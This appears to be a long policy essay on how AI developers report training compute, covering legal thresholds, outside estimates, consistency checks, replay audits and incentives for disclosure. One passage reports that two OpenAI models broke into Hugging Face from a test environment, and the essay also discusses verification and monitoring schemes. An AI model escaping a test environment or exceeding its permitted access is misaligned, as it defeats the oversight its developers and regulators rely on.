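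Outsiders can still learn a little from the public lists. If the larger run's model appears on the Commission's list, a monitor can infer that training it probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but not that it took 20 times that much. A company on New York's list has presumably trained, or begun to train, at least one model above 10²⁶ operations, but the list doesn't have to identify the model.

In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would let more officials see the reports, but research institutes would still have to estimate the compute.

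Regulators have much better access, at least in law. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* that the AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn. But the office's capacity is limited. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began.

To use a power to request information, officials also need to know what to request. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. This was a security incident, but officials also can't request documentation for a training run they don't know about.

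Under the state laws, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must generally describe and justify each redaction, and keep the full version for five years. If the public reports ever covered compute, this rule would help monitors, because readers would at least know that a redacted figure existed.

### Why thresholds encourage narrow counting

A developer just below a threshold avoids every duty attached to it, so it has a reason to leave out from its count any item whose status is unclear. The state laws count the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but they don't mention recomputation, discarded branches or synthetic data, which leaves the status of those items unclear.

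Counting only pretraining and reinforcement learning, a project 65 times the size of the example run, with the same proportions, would use 9.4 × 10²⁵ operations, so its model would not be a frontier model under either state law. Adding synthetic data brings the total to 1.04 × 10²⁶, and counting everything brings it to 1.42 × 10²⁶. The developer could choose the lowest total in good faith, and because it doesn't have to report the total or its parts, nobody outside would know it had made a choice.

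The type of arithmetic could matter too. The EU threshold refers only to floating-point operations. Heim recommended the broader term "operations" so that the type of arithmetic would not matter. The state laws avoid the problem by naming integer operations as well.

More precise rules would help make the figures in the technical documentation comparable and verifiable, and the AI Act lets the Commission adopt binding methods for measuring and calculating them.

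Another remedy would be to require every developer above, say, half the threshold to file an itemised account, and let the regulator add up the items. Developers would then have a reason to stay below the lower threshold, but a much weaker one, because crossing it would only mean filing the account.

### The argument over compute thresholds

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is the best available first filter, with a threshold deciding which models get a closer look. They say tests of the model should then help decide which precautions it needs. They advise against choosing precautions based on compute alone, which they call an imperfect proxy for risk.

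The case for using compute as a legal threshold rests largely on timing and cost. A developer can calculate compute before training starts, so a law can require precautions during the run, such as better protection against theft of the model. Benchmarks can't be used this early because they need a model to test. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold excludes most small companies and academic groups. And a cloud provider could confirm that a customer had used more than a certain amount of compute without seeing the model or its data.

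Heim also argues that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. A score on one benchmark is easier to lower without making the model less capable.

The main objection to the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is that capable models now need less compute. When Heim wrote in April 2024, no publicly known model had reached the threshold, so it looked comfortably ahead of the field. Anthropic's disclosure that some of its models have since advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is strong evidence for the objection. If the state laws count compute as Anthropic did, those models are not frontier models in California or New York.

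Better training methods weaken the claim that compute is hard to game. At any given time, less compute tends to mean a worse model. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years. Its developer would then be outside both state laws without having tried to avoid them.

Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators update thresholds and add other measures. The EU is better placed to do this because the Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can already designate a capable model that falls below it. The Act gives more efficient hardware as one reason to amend the threshold. Heim objects that cheaper computation lets more developers reach 10²⁵ FLOP but doesn't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP any more capable.

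The state laws define a frontier model by compute alone, so the objection is more serious for them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers. Verification would be much easier if developers published their compute.

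Lowering the state threshold to 10²⁵, as Anthropic recommends, would cover more of the capable models but also many that pose little risk. That is a serious drawback if every model above the threshold needs extensive safety work, but much less of one if developers only have to file a run report. The threshold for reporting compute could therefore reasonably be much lower than the threshold for more demanding duties.

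## Reading and checking reports, and what this saves

A lower threshold for reporting compute would produce many more reports, which monitors would have to read and check. That takes time, but so does estimating a model's compute from whatever its developer published. Epoch AI's documentation describes the steps for making these estimates.

### Working without a report

Suppose the group behind the example run had announced only that its model had 32 billion parameters and took about a month to train on around 1,000 H100s. A monitor would first have to notice the model. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff follow the news, developers' releases and benchmark results, and check the bibliographies of notable papers. They try to add the most prominent models within days, but others can take months.

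The monitor then looks for facts that determine the compute and usually finds few. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database held 3,731 models. It had a parameter count for 64% of them, the chip type for 32%, the number of chips for 23%, the training time for 15% and the MFU for 2%. It had a compute figure for only 38%.

The announcement doesn't give the number of tokens, so the monitor can't count operations and has to multiply chips by time. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, 1,000 chips would perform 1.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. Utilisation of 30% to 50% would give 0.77 to 1.28 × 10²⁴. The actual total for pretraining and reinforcement learning was 1.45 × 10²⁴, above that range mainly because the "month" left out reinforcement learning. The estimate would still be within the margin of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade.

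Real estimates depend on similar assumptions. Epoch AI estimated the training compute for one version of ImageGPT, an early OpenAI model that generates images, from a statement that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. It assumed 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation, which gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Meta's Llama 2 70B is one of the best-documented models in the database, and both methods work for it. The chips and hours give 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP at an assumed 40% utilisation, and counting operations gives 8.4 × 10²³. The entry also lists a utilisation of 41.9%, but Epoch AI apparently derived this figure from the compute, so it can't be used to check the compute. Dividing 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about midway between the two estimates, by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives exactly 41.9%.

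When Epoch AI has to estimate compute from benchmark scores, it fits a curve to each benchmark using models whose compute is known, then reads off how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. This works only if the new model is about as efficient as the others. A developer with much better methods would reach the same scores with less compute, and the estimate would be too high.

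Monitors also have to revise their work. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that staff may at first leave out a compute estimate and add it after further effort. Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December 2026 led Vladimir_Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of frontier models, to make a more drastic revision in a comment under backslashN's post. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and were initially trained on 120 tokens per parameter in 8-bit arithmetic. The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter in 16-bit arithmetic.

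By the 6ND formula, that lowers the estimate fourfold, from 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 7.3 × 10²⁵. The hardware needed falls only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because 16-bit operations take about twice as long. Nesov had to change the model's size, its data and its number format together, and other combinations of the three would fit "less than 10²⁶" just as well.

### Working with a report

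The monitor opens the data file from the run report for Example-32B and adds up the items that their counting rule includes. Epoch AI's rule includes two items, which total 1.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If both were wrong by their full margins in the same direction, the total would be off by about 6%. The monitor can then run a few automatic checks, note that the group didn't record its reinforcement learning hardware, and save the report's version number in case the report is later corrected.

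Epoch AI would grade both the reported figure and the outside estimate "Confident", so its grades would not show most of this improvement. A database that includes run reports should therefore store each report's own range.

### The hours saved

Epoch AI's documentation doesn't give the hours of work behind each entry, so the illustrative estimate below uses invented hours. The number of models is realistic, since the database grew from 3,545 models on 13 June 2026 to 3,731 in late November, or about 400 a year. The estimate assumes that a quarter of them are poorly documented.

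| Task | Models | Hours each without reports | Hours each with reports | Total without reports | Total with reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-documented models | 300 | 2 | 0.5 | 600 | 150 |
| Poorly documented models | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Spot checks of one report in 20 | 20 | – | 20 | – | 400 |
| **Monitor's time** | | | | **1,600** | **600** |
| Developers' time | 400 | – | 8 | – | 3,200 |
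| **Everyone's time** | | | | **1,600** | **3,800** |

Reports would save this monitor 1,000 hours a year but take developers 3,200 hours to prepare. With only one monitor, they are not worthwhile if the only aim is to save time. But several institutes and regulators may study the same models, and each would otherwise repeat the work. If they share the spot checks, reports save time overall once there are three monitors, taking 4,200 hours instead of 4,800. Automatic logging would help even more. If software filled in most of each report and developers spent only two hours on it, the total with one monitor would be 1,400 hours, less than that monitor now spends alone.

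The saving also depends on who reports. If only the developers of the 300 well-documented models filed reports, the monitor would need 1,450 hours, including time for 15 spot checks. If only the developers of the other 100 did, it would need 750 hours. A voluntary scheme could easily attract the first group, because developers who already publish their details have the least to lose by reporting.

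Twenty hours is enough to spot-check one run's records but not to investigate a company. METR's work inside Anthropic took about 1,100 hours, assuming 40-hour weeks.

### Errors in outside estimates

The gain in accuracy is probably worth more than the hours saved. When a monitor averages many estimates, independent errors mostly cancel. If the estimates for 50 models were each within a factor of three of the truth, with 90% confidence, and their errors were independent, their geometric average would be within about 17% of the true average. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, however many models the monitor adds. McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, which would be an error of this kind.

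A shared error can distort a trend if it affects some years more than others. Suppose outsiders estimate that a developer's largest run grew 25-fold in two years, or 5× a year. If the later estimate was three times too high and the earlier one was right, the run grew only 8.3-fold, or 2.9× a year.

The same mistake makes progress in efficiency look too slow. Suppose a 2025 model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a 2026 model gets the same score on a capability index. Outsiders estimate that the newer model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they conclude that efficiency doubled. If it actually took 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency rose sixfold.

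This holds only if the error affects only the newer model. If outsiders had overestimated both models threefold, their estimate of the gain would be right, but if they had overestimated only the older one, the newer model would be less efficient. Anthropic's disclosure concerns models released in 2026, which suggests outsiders have underestimated recent gains. But its earlier correction about Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests some older figures were too high as well.

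Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025 that the compute needed to reach a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. Their statistical model is

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k how strongly capability rises with compute, and b the quality of the methods. They calculated k from three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at four sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

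Overestimating one model's compute threefold lowers its b by 0.18, which hides about seven months of progress. If outside estimates had drifted from correct to three times too high over three years, the true rate would be about 8.5 instead of 6. Ho and colleagues' data predate the models in Anthropic's disclosure, so there is no particular reason to apply that correction to their figure.

Their own uncertainty is much larger, with a range from 1 to 50, and most of it comes from k. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Better compute figures for a few leading models would hardly narrow this range. Run reports from several developers for every size of a model family would help, because k can be measured only by training the same recipe at different scales.

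Ho and colleagues also dropped distilled models from this analysis because much of the compute behind them is used outside the final run. An itemised report that named the teacher model and gave the compute for synthetic data might let researchers include them.

Estimates of compute based on benchmark scores will probably get worse. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. If he is right, monitors will be able to infer less and less about compute from a high score.

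### Checks that need no special access

A run report contains several figures that depend on one another, so a monitor can look for contradictions.

| Check | Result for Example-32B | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations counted from the model, against chips × time | 1.15 and 1.16 × 10²⁴ FLOP | A misplaced decimal point, a missing cluster, a wrong peak speed | Tokens and chip-hours that are wrong by the same factor |
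| Reinforcement learning tokens, against reported FLOP | 3.07 and 3.00 × 10²³ FLOP | Missing generation or learning | Work missing from both figures |
| Energy ÷ chip-hours | 764 watts per chip, including the server | Large omissions of chips or hours | Omissions below about 40% |
| Loss against compute | Needs other reports that use the same test text | Errors of tenfold or more | Anything better methods could explain |

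The 2% gap in reinforcement learning comes from rounding the token count to 1.2 trillion, so the monitor can ignore it.

To check the energy, the monitor needs to know how much power a server can draw. NVIDIA's DGX H100, on which Epoch AI bases its allowance for servers, draws up to 10.2 kilowatts with eight chips, or 1,275 watts per chip. If the example group had left out half of its chip-hours but copied the energy from its meters, dividing the energy by the chip-hours would give 1,529 watts per chip, which is more than such a server can draw. If it had left out a fifth, the result would be 956 watts, and nobody would notice the error because that is below the limit.

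The loss check is the weakest. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a group that reported half its actual compute would seem less than five months ahead of its time. Some groups really are that far ahead, so a surprisingly low loss is a reason to ask questions but poor evidence of a false report.

Outsiders can check capability scores more directly by repeating the test on a released model. Epoch AI has compared developers' scores on the science test GPQA with its own results for the same models. Its standard errors are around 2–3%, so the comparison should reveal an exaggeration of ten points but not one of two. Outsiders can't repeat the test on models that only the developer can use.

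These checks are much better at finding mistakes than lies. A group that wanted to hide half of its pretraining could report 3 trillion tokens, 512 chips and 310 megawatt-hours. The two compute methods would agree on about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the power per chip would still be 764 watts, and only the loss would look slightly too good for that much compute. No check on one report can reveal a second, unreported run.

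### What an auditor's access adds

An auditor inside the company can compare the report with records that are harder to falsify together, such as the full log, the saved checkpoints and the cloud provider's invoices. The auditor can also repeat parts of the training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tests this on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for 100 steps with a checkpoint every five. Before training, the researchers planted a false loss at step 19, a false parameter-update size at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51. The auditing software then replayed a sample of steps. The first seven passed, but step 35 failed because the recorded update size was zero and the recalculated size was 0.085.

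That audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds of training. A 40% overhead would be far too much for a large run, but an auditor could replay a much smaller share. If the example group kept a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, each interval would take about 63 minutes on the full cluster. Replaying ten random intervals would add 1.3% to the pretraining compute, and if a tenth of all intervals were false, the auditor would have a 65% chance of catching at least one. To hide half of the pretraining, the group would have to falsify entries throughout the log. If it deleted steps instead, training from one checkpoint would no longer produce the next.

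Replay still can't find a run that is missing from the records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and match each copy to a declared run, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build a hidden cluster. Shavit presents this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023 could not easily be included, because many lacked the necessary security features.

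*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a simpler approach called compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator adds up its declared uses and compares the total with what its chips could have done. A hidden run can be no larger than the difference. Recomputation complicates the sum, because the chips might have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run declared as 10²⁵. A run report that lists recomputation separately removes this difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests estimating total use with sensors outside the chips, so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the operator's software.

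*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) extends the accounting to a whole company. The company would log every job in chip-hours, with its owner, code and data, and publish a breakdown perhaps every two weeks for an outside auditor to verify. It would also describe about 30 projects drawn at random, in proportion to their compute, from the category it says doesn't advance capabilities. A training run disguised as safety research that used 5% of that category's compute would have a 79% chance of being in the sample.

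Dean and Larsen don't consider this basic version robust enough to verify a slowdown, during which companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. For Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 6% is about $600 million by You's estimate. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

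Auditors therefore need both accounts that limit how much compute could be missing and direct access to the models and logs. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The stricter methods are less mature, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for early trials of its more demanding levels of audit. It also calls for independent teams to try to fool the monitoring equipment or build a hidden system, to test whether the auditors would notice.

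## Why research groups do not report, and what persuades them

Most groups don't write reports, which leaves auditors with nothing to check. Academic groups rarely have secrets to protect, but nobody rewards them for reporting their compute or requires them to do it. Developers of open models release the model but often not the records of its training. Companies competing at the frontier have good records and strong reasons to keep them private.

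### Academic groups

In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search 6,517 foundation model papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Only 16.5% gave the number of GPUs, and 24.2% gave the type.

Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, found higher reporting rates than Hao and colleagues did. In 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences, the share that gave both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Part of the difference between the studies may come from papers that only tested a company's model over the internet and so had no GPUs to report. Hao and colleagues' software also missed some answers, but this explains only a few percentage points of the difference. In tests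 by Chen and colleagues, the same language model found 84% of the GPU names that human readers had marked.

To report compute, a paper must give the running time as well as the hardware. Chen and colleagues sampled 240 papers that reported their GPUs and found that only 38% gave any indication of the compute used. If that share held for the 2025 papers that gave both the type and number of their hardware, about one paper in five overall would have given a monitor enough information for even a rough estimate.

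Researchers seem to have the records and the time to report, contrary to the usual explanation. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers and gave each respondent a $20 gift card. Respondents stated the number of GPUs for 288 papers and the GPU-hours for 281. The 24 papers without a GPU count had used different hardware. The software had found the number of GPUs in only 116 of the papers, and the hours in about 32.

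That last figure corrects Hao and colleagues, who write that 249 of the PDFs contained GPU-hours. That is almost certainly the number that lacked them, because they give a missing rate of 88.6%, which is 249 out of 281. Their figures for GPU numbers and types fit the same pattern.

Nearly all the survey respondents could supply a compute figure that their papers had left out. The main obstacle to reporting it, for them, was that nobody had insisted on it. However, people who volunteer for a survey about compute probably know more about their own use than most researchers do, and some may have answered from memory.

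The published figures also tend to be too low. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could compare the number of GPUs in the paper with the number its author gave them. In 46% of cases, authors had used more GPUs than they reported, and in 15% they had used fewer. Respondents said they had left out experiments that didn't make it into the paper, or had used several clusters and described only the set-up that ran most of the experiments. The underreporting seems to come from the lack of a rule for what to count more than from an attempt to deceive.

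Some groups don't report compute because they have no record of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) answers "No" to NeurIPS's question about compute because the researchers used a local cluster that didn't log it. It adds that a modern GPU could repeat the experiments in less than 24 hours. A monitor can still derive an upper limit from that estimate, since an H100 running at its full 16-bit speed for a day would perform 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold.

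Conference checklists have probably improved reporting. The language conferences share a checklist that asks about compute, and Hao and colleagues found that conferences that enforce such requirements tend to have higher reporting rates. Wider use of GPUs could partly explain the rise in reporting that Chen and colleagues found, but it alone would not explain why, among papers that named a GPU, the share that also gave the number of GPUs rose from about half to 86%. Neither study separates the effect of a checklist from other changes over the same years.

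A checklist is a weak tool if any answer is accepted. *Please Report Your Compute* noted in 2023 that NeurIPS generally didn't strictly enforce its request for compute reporting. Even a "Yes" doesn't guarantee that a paper reports its total compute. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the answer is "Yes", but the justification promises details only for experiments that "required considerable compute".

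Checklists also leave the figures scattered through prose, which makes them hard to collect. Chen and colleagues ran about 274 million tokens of text through a language model to recover GPU types and numbers. Two experienced readers working from agreed guidelines recorded the same number of GPUs for only 87.5% of the papers they both read. A form with a field for the number of GPUs would have avoided most of this work.

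Researchers get little credit for filling in a reporting form, and some may worry that a small budget will make their work look unimportant. The evidence for that worry is weak. Chen and colleagues found that a paper with ten times as much GPU capability ranked only 3.5 percentage points higher for citations, after they adjusted for year, conference and topic. Their analysis covers only papers that disclosed their hardware, so it can't show what happens to authors who would rather not disclose it.

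Chen and colleagues also found that adding authors' type of institution and collaborations to a paper's year, conference and topic did little to improve predictions of whether it would report its hardware. A field's habits therefore seem to matter more than a group's wealth, so conferences are a sensible place to start encouraging reporting.

### Developers of open models

A developer that releases a model's weights can hardly keep its architecture secret, because anyone can download the files and count the parameters. The files don't show how many tokens the model was trained on, how long training took or how many versions failed. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, describes the attention layers down to the size of each part, but gives the amount of training data only as "trillions of tokens". For a model with 32 billion active parameters, that could mean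 anything from 2 to 20 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10²³ to 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of compute.

Full disclosure also requires a developer to publish unflattering facts. The reports on Olmo 3 and Beam are useful to monitors largely because their developers admitted to crashes, idle chips and low utilisation, when they could have quoted only their best figures.

Research groups that release a model's weights clearly benefit, because more people use the model. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models, whose weights are available to download, were the most frequently used in foundation-model research. Releasing training records probably adds few users, because someone who wants to adapt a model needs the weights much more than the number of chips used to train it. The records matter more to the much smaller audience of researchers who want to reproduce the training or learn from its failures.

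Conviction may therefore explain full disclosure better than commercial gain does. Interconnects' *Transparency and (shifting) priority stacks* describes several reasons for supporting openness. Its writer worries mainly about the concentration of power, while others expect open models to enlarge the market for AI, and still others want to monitor what frontier developers can do. Developers with any of these aims could fill in the same run report, but their reasons may not last. A company that opens its models to enlarge its market has no obvious reason to document its discarded branches, and it could stop releasing models altogether if the market changed.

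The EU's documentation duty exempts openly licensed models without systemic risk, so these developers have little legal incentive to report. For those that already want to be open, the best solution is to make reporting easy. Automatic logs would do this, as would a standard data file distributed with the weights, so that every copy of the model includes its training record.

### Competing companies

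*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) is the third edition of an annual assessment of how much model developers disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This edition added new indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Wan nevertheless concludes that transparency has deteriorated. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, though the overall averages don't show how much disclosure of compute changed.

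Companies were more willing to publish test results than compute figures, but they often gave too little detail about their methods for others to repeat the tests. This is to be expected when disclosure is voluntary, because a high score helps sell a model, while a compute figure mostly helps monitors and competitors.

**Trade secrets.** 机器之心 describes the pretraining loss curve as the research information that frontier developers guard most closely, because it reflects the quality of their data, architecture and algorithms. Loss and compute together would reveal even more, since they would show how efficiently a company uses compute to reduce loss. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's assessment, citing the risk of speeding up other developers.

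A compute total can show a competitor that something is possible, even though the total alone doesn't explain how to train a better model. When McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had reached the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a company planning a much larger run learned that it might do better to look for improved methods first.

**Legal exposure.** An exact figure can make a company subject to a law or contradict something it told a regulator, and investors may rely on it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, and a company selling shares presumably has its lawyers check every number it publishes. A run report with ranges, methods and a record of corrections should reduce the risk, because it is harder to call a figure misleading if the company labelled it as an estimate, though a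 cautious lawyer may still think it safer to publish nothing.

Companies have reasons to report a low compute figure. It makes their methods look better than their rivals' and may keep them below a legal threshold. The example group could truthfully announce that pretraining took 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 47% less than the 2.18 × 10²⁴ in its full itemised account.

McCandlish's statement was also flattering to Anthropic. According to 机器之心, he added that many of the company's models had used far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but he didn't give individual totals. Nothing suggests that the statement was wrong, but monitors should expect a company that chooses its own counting rule to choose one that gives a low total, and should treat an unexplained total as a minimum.

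### The exchange of loss curves

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows that competitors will sometimes publish data they had long kept secret. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's curve "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

OpenAI benefited almost immediately from publishing the data. Two days later, on 24 November, Cotra, Denain and a colleague at METR published an analysis that also discussed what further data would help. Others at METR praised the company publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, thanked OpenAI and remarked that it had shared more than Anthropic.

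It had become noticeable that Anthropic had not published its own curve. Cotra said she hoped other companies would follow OpenAI, and on 30 November Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to do so, adding that the companies' losses didn't have to be comparable at first. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI's post, "responding in kind".

Anthropic probably had reasons to answer besides reciprocity. Kaplan wanted to argue that loss was a poor basis for limits on training, and the company's own data made the argument more convincing. Anthropic had also published measurements of its research in September, so it was already inclined to disclose more. Answering took little work, because developers measure loss anyway.

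The exchange also suggests that secrecy depends partly on what competitors have already revealed. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected, without inside information, that the unredacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic contained the company's losses. If he was right, Anthropic published in December what it had considered too sensitive in early November, and the main change in between was OpenAI's disclosure.

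Anthropic answered with the same kind of data that OpenAI had chosen to publish. Neither company published its curve with the compute for each model, which Raschka had wanted to see. Both companies also had an interest in the wider project, since OpenAI had proposed common limits and Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. The exchange is therefore weaker evidence of how companies that want neither limits nor a slowdown would respond. Google, which Mowshowitz had also named, did not take part in the exchange.

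If one company published how much compute it used to train its older models, its competitors might feel pressure to do the same. The first company would lose little, because rivals can learn only a limited amount from the size of a two-year-old training run.

### What the White House accord requires

Six US companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (*AISN #83*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks, who wrote that issue, explain that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

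*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether the models break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

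None of these layers requires a company to publish its training compute, data or loss. The auditor's findings go to the board, and the public may never see them. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Basu describes it as deliberately light-touch and reports that Amodei considered it only "a start".

The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety, which may be the most useful commitment for monitors, though a less prominent one. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited this commitment when he argued for a discussion of perplexity. The companies could use the same meetings to agree on a counting rule and a template for run reports.

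NVIDIA's participation would help because the company makes both the chips and the software that reads their counters. It could build a standard log into that software so that each developer wouldn't have to write its own. The accord mentions possible later laws or regulations, so any standard the companies agree on could become a starting point for lawmakers. But nothing obliges the companies to agree on one, and the developers that didn't sign, including all the Chinese ones, would not take part in the discussion.

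### Matching remedies to obstacles

| Remedy | Obstacle it addresses | Who it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Effort and missing records | Academic groups, open developers | Companies already have records |
| Conference requirements | No penalty for leaving compute out | Academic groups | Companies can release models without a paper |
| Funders' conditions | No penalty, and no money for record-keeping | Publicly funded groups | No hold over companies that pay for their own runs |
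| Ranges | Trade secrets, fear of errors | Companies | Wide or one-sided ranges reveal little |
| Delayed publication | Value of fresh data to competitors | Companies | Recent changes stay hidden |
| Confidential pooling | Trade secrets | Companies | The public sees only totals |
| Reciprocal disclosure | Fear of being the only one to publish | Companies | Non-participants can read the data too |

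Automatic logging works best if the people who run a shared cluster install it. A single installation then covers every group that uses the cluster, and each researcher can receive a statement of a project's chip-hours and energy. This would have helped the group whose cluster kept no log, and those who reported only one of their several set-ups. It would make little difference to Hao and colleagues' respondents who knew their figures but left them out, so a conference would still have to ask for the figures.

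A conference can enforce its requirement with little effort if its submission site rejects forms that lack a number and a unit. Authors without records could instead enter a range or "not recorded", with a reason. Organisers could check a small random sample against the cluster's records. They should judge only whether the form is complete and honest, because authors who expect reviewers to penalise a high or low figure will be tempted to adjust it.

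Funders could reach many of the same researchers. Of the 998 papers whose type of funder Hao and colleagues could identify, about 85% had government funding. These government-funded papers made up 13% of all the papers they examined, but the true share is probably much higher because most papers didn't name a funder. A funder could require a run report before making the last payment on a grant, and could also pay for logging on the clusters its researchers use. Paying for logging may well achieve more, since the logging still works after the grant has ended.

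**Ranges.** McCandlish's "less than 10²⁶" protects Anthropic well but gives monitors little information, because it has no lower limit. Monitors could not calculate a growth rate from two such statements about successive years. If a company instead gave ranges whose upper end was twice the lower, monitors could still follow the trend. For example, if its largest run grew 25-fold in two years, or 5× a year, a monitor who used the middle of each range would estimate growth of between 3.5× and 7.1× a year in the worst case. Combining estimates from several companies would usually narrow this spread.

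Delaying a report makes its figures less useful to competitors. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train a year ago would take less than 2 × 10²⁵ today, so the original total is a poor guide to what a competitor should do next. Monitors can still use it to correct their estimates of past growth.

But a delay can hide what monitors most want to see early. METR dates the acceleration in OpenAI's loss to February 2026. If OpenAI had held back each model's loss for a year, the curve it published in November would have ended three months before the acceleration began. A reasonable compromise would be to give regulators or auditors the figures immediately and publish them after a year, or sooner if the trend changes sharply.

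**Pooling and reciprocity.** An independent body could collect each company's figures through the confidential reporting that Chan and colleagues recommend, then publish them all on the same day once an agreed number of companies had reported. No company would have to go first, and any that refused would be easy to identify. Competitors would also avoid exchanging sensitive information directly, which can cause problems under competition law.

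### Whether public data would speed up competitors

Some of the companies' secrecy may be good for safety. If published data help every developer train stronger models sooner, monitors will have less time to react to what they learn.

The objection that reporting helps competitors is more serious for some data than for others. Total energy, chip-hours and compute mostly show how much a company spent. The ratio of tokens to parameters, or the share of compute that went to reinforcement learning, reveals more about its methods. The composition of the training data and the results of failed experiments could save a competitor months of work. A run report needs only token and FLOP counts for these last two, but its itemised account does reveal how a company divided its compute. A frontier company could therefore publish one total under a named counting rule and give the separate items to an auditor.

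Public data can also worry competitors into moving faster. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased models, and 机器之心 noted that the one from November scored well above the company's best released model. That result is a valuable early warning for a monitor, but competitors can also see from it how far they may soon fall behind, and an executive could respond by cutting the time for safety tests. The same problem applies to any measurement of a model before its release, so the case for confidentiality is stronger for these results than for the compute of a model already on sale.

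Secrecy can also speed up a race. Outsiders generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and a competitor that made the same mistake would have had reason to plan larger runs than it needed. Nobody has measured whether secrecy or disclosure has the stronger effect. Publishing compute totals probably helps competitors little, because a company needs methods and chips to catch up, and a total provides neither. The arguments for and against publishing loss are more evenly balanced, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the most to lose, both decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.
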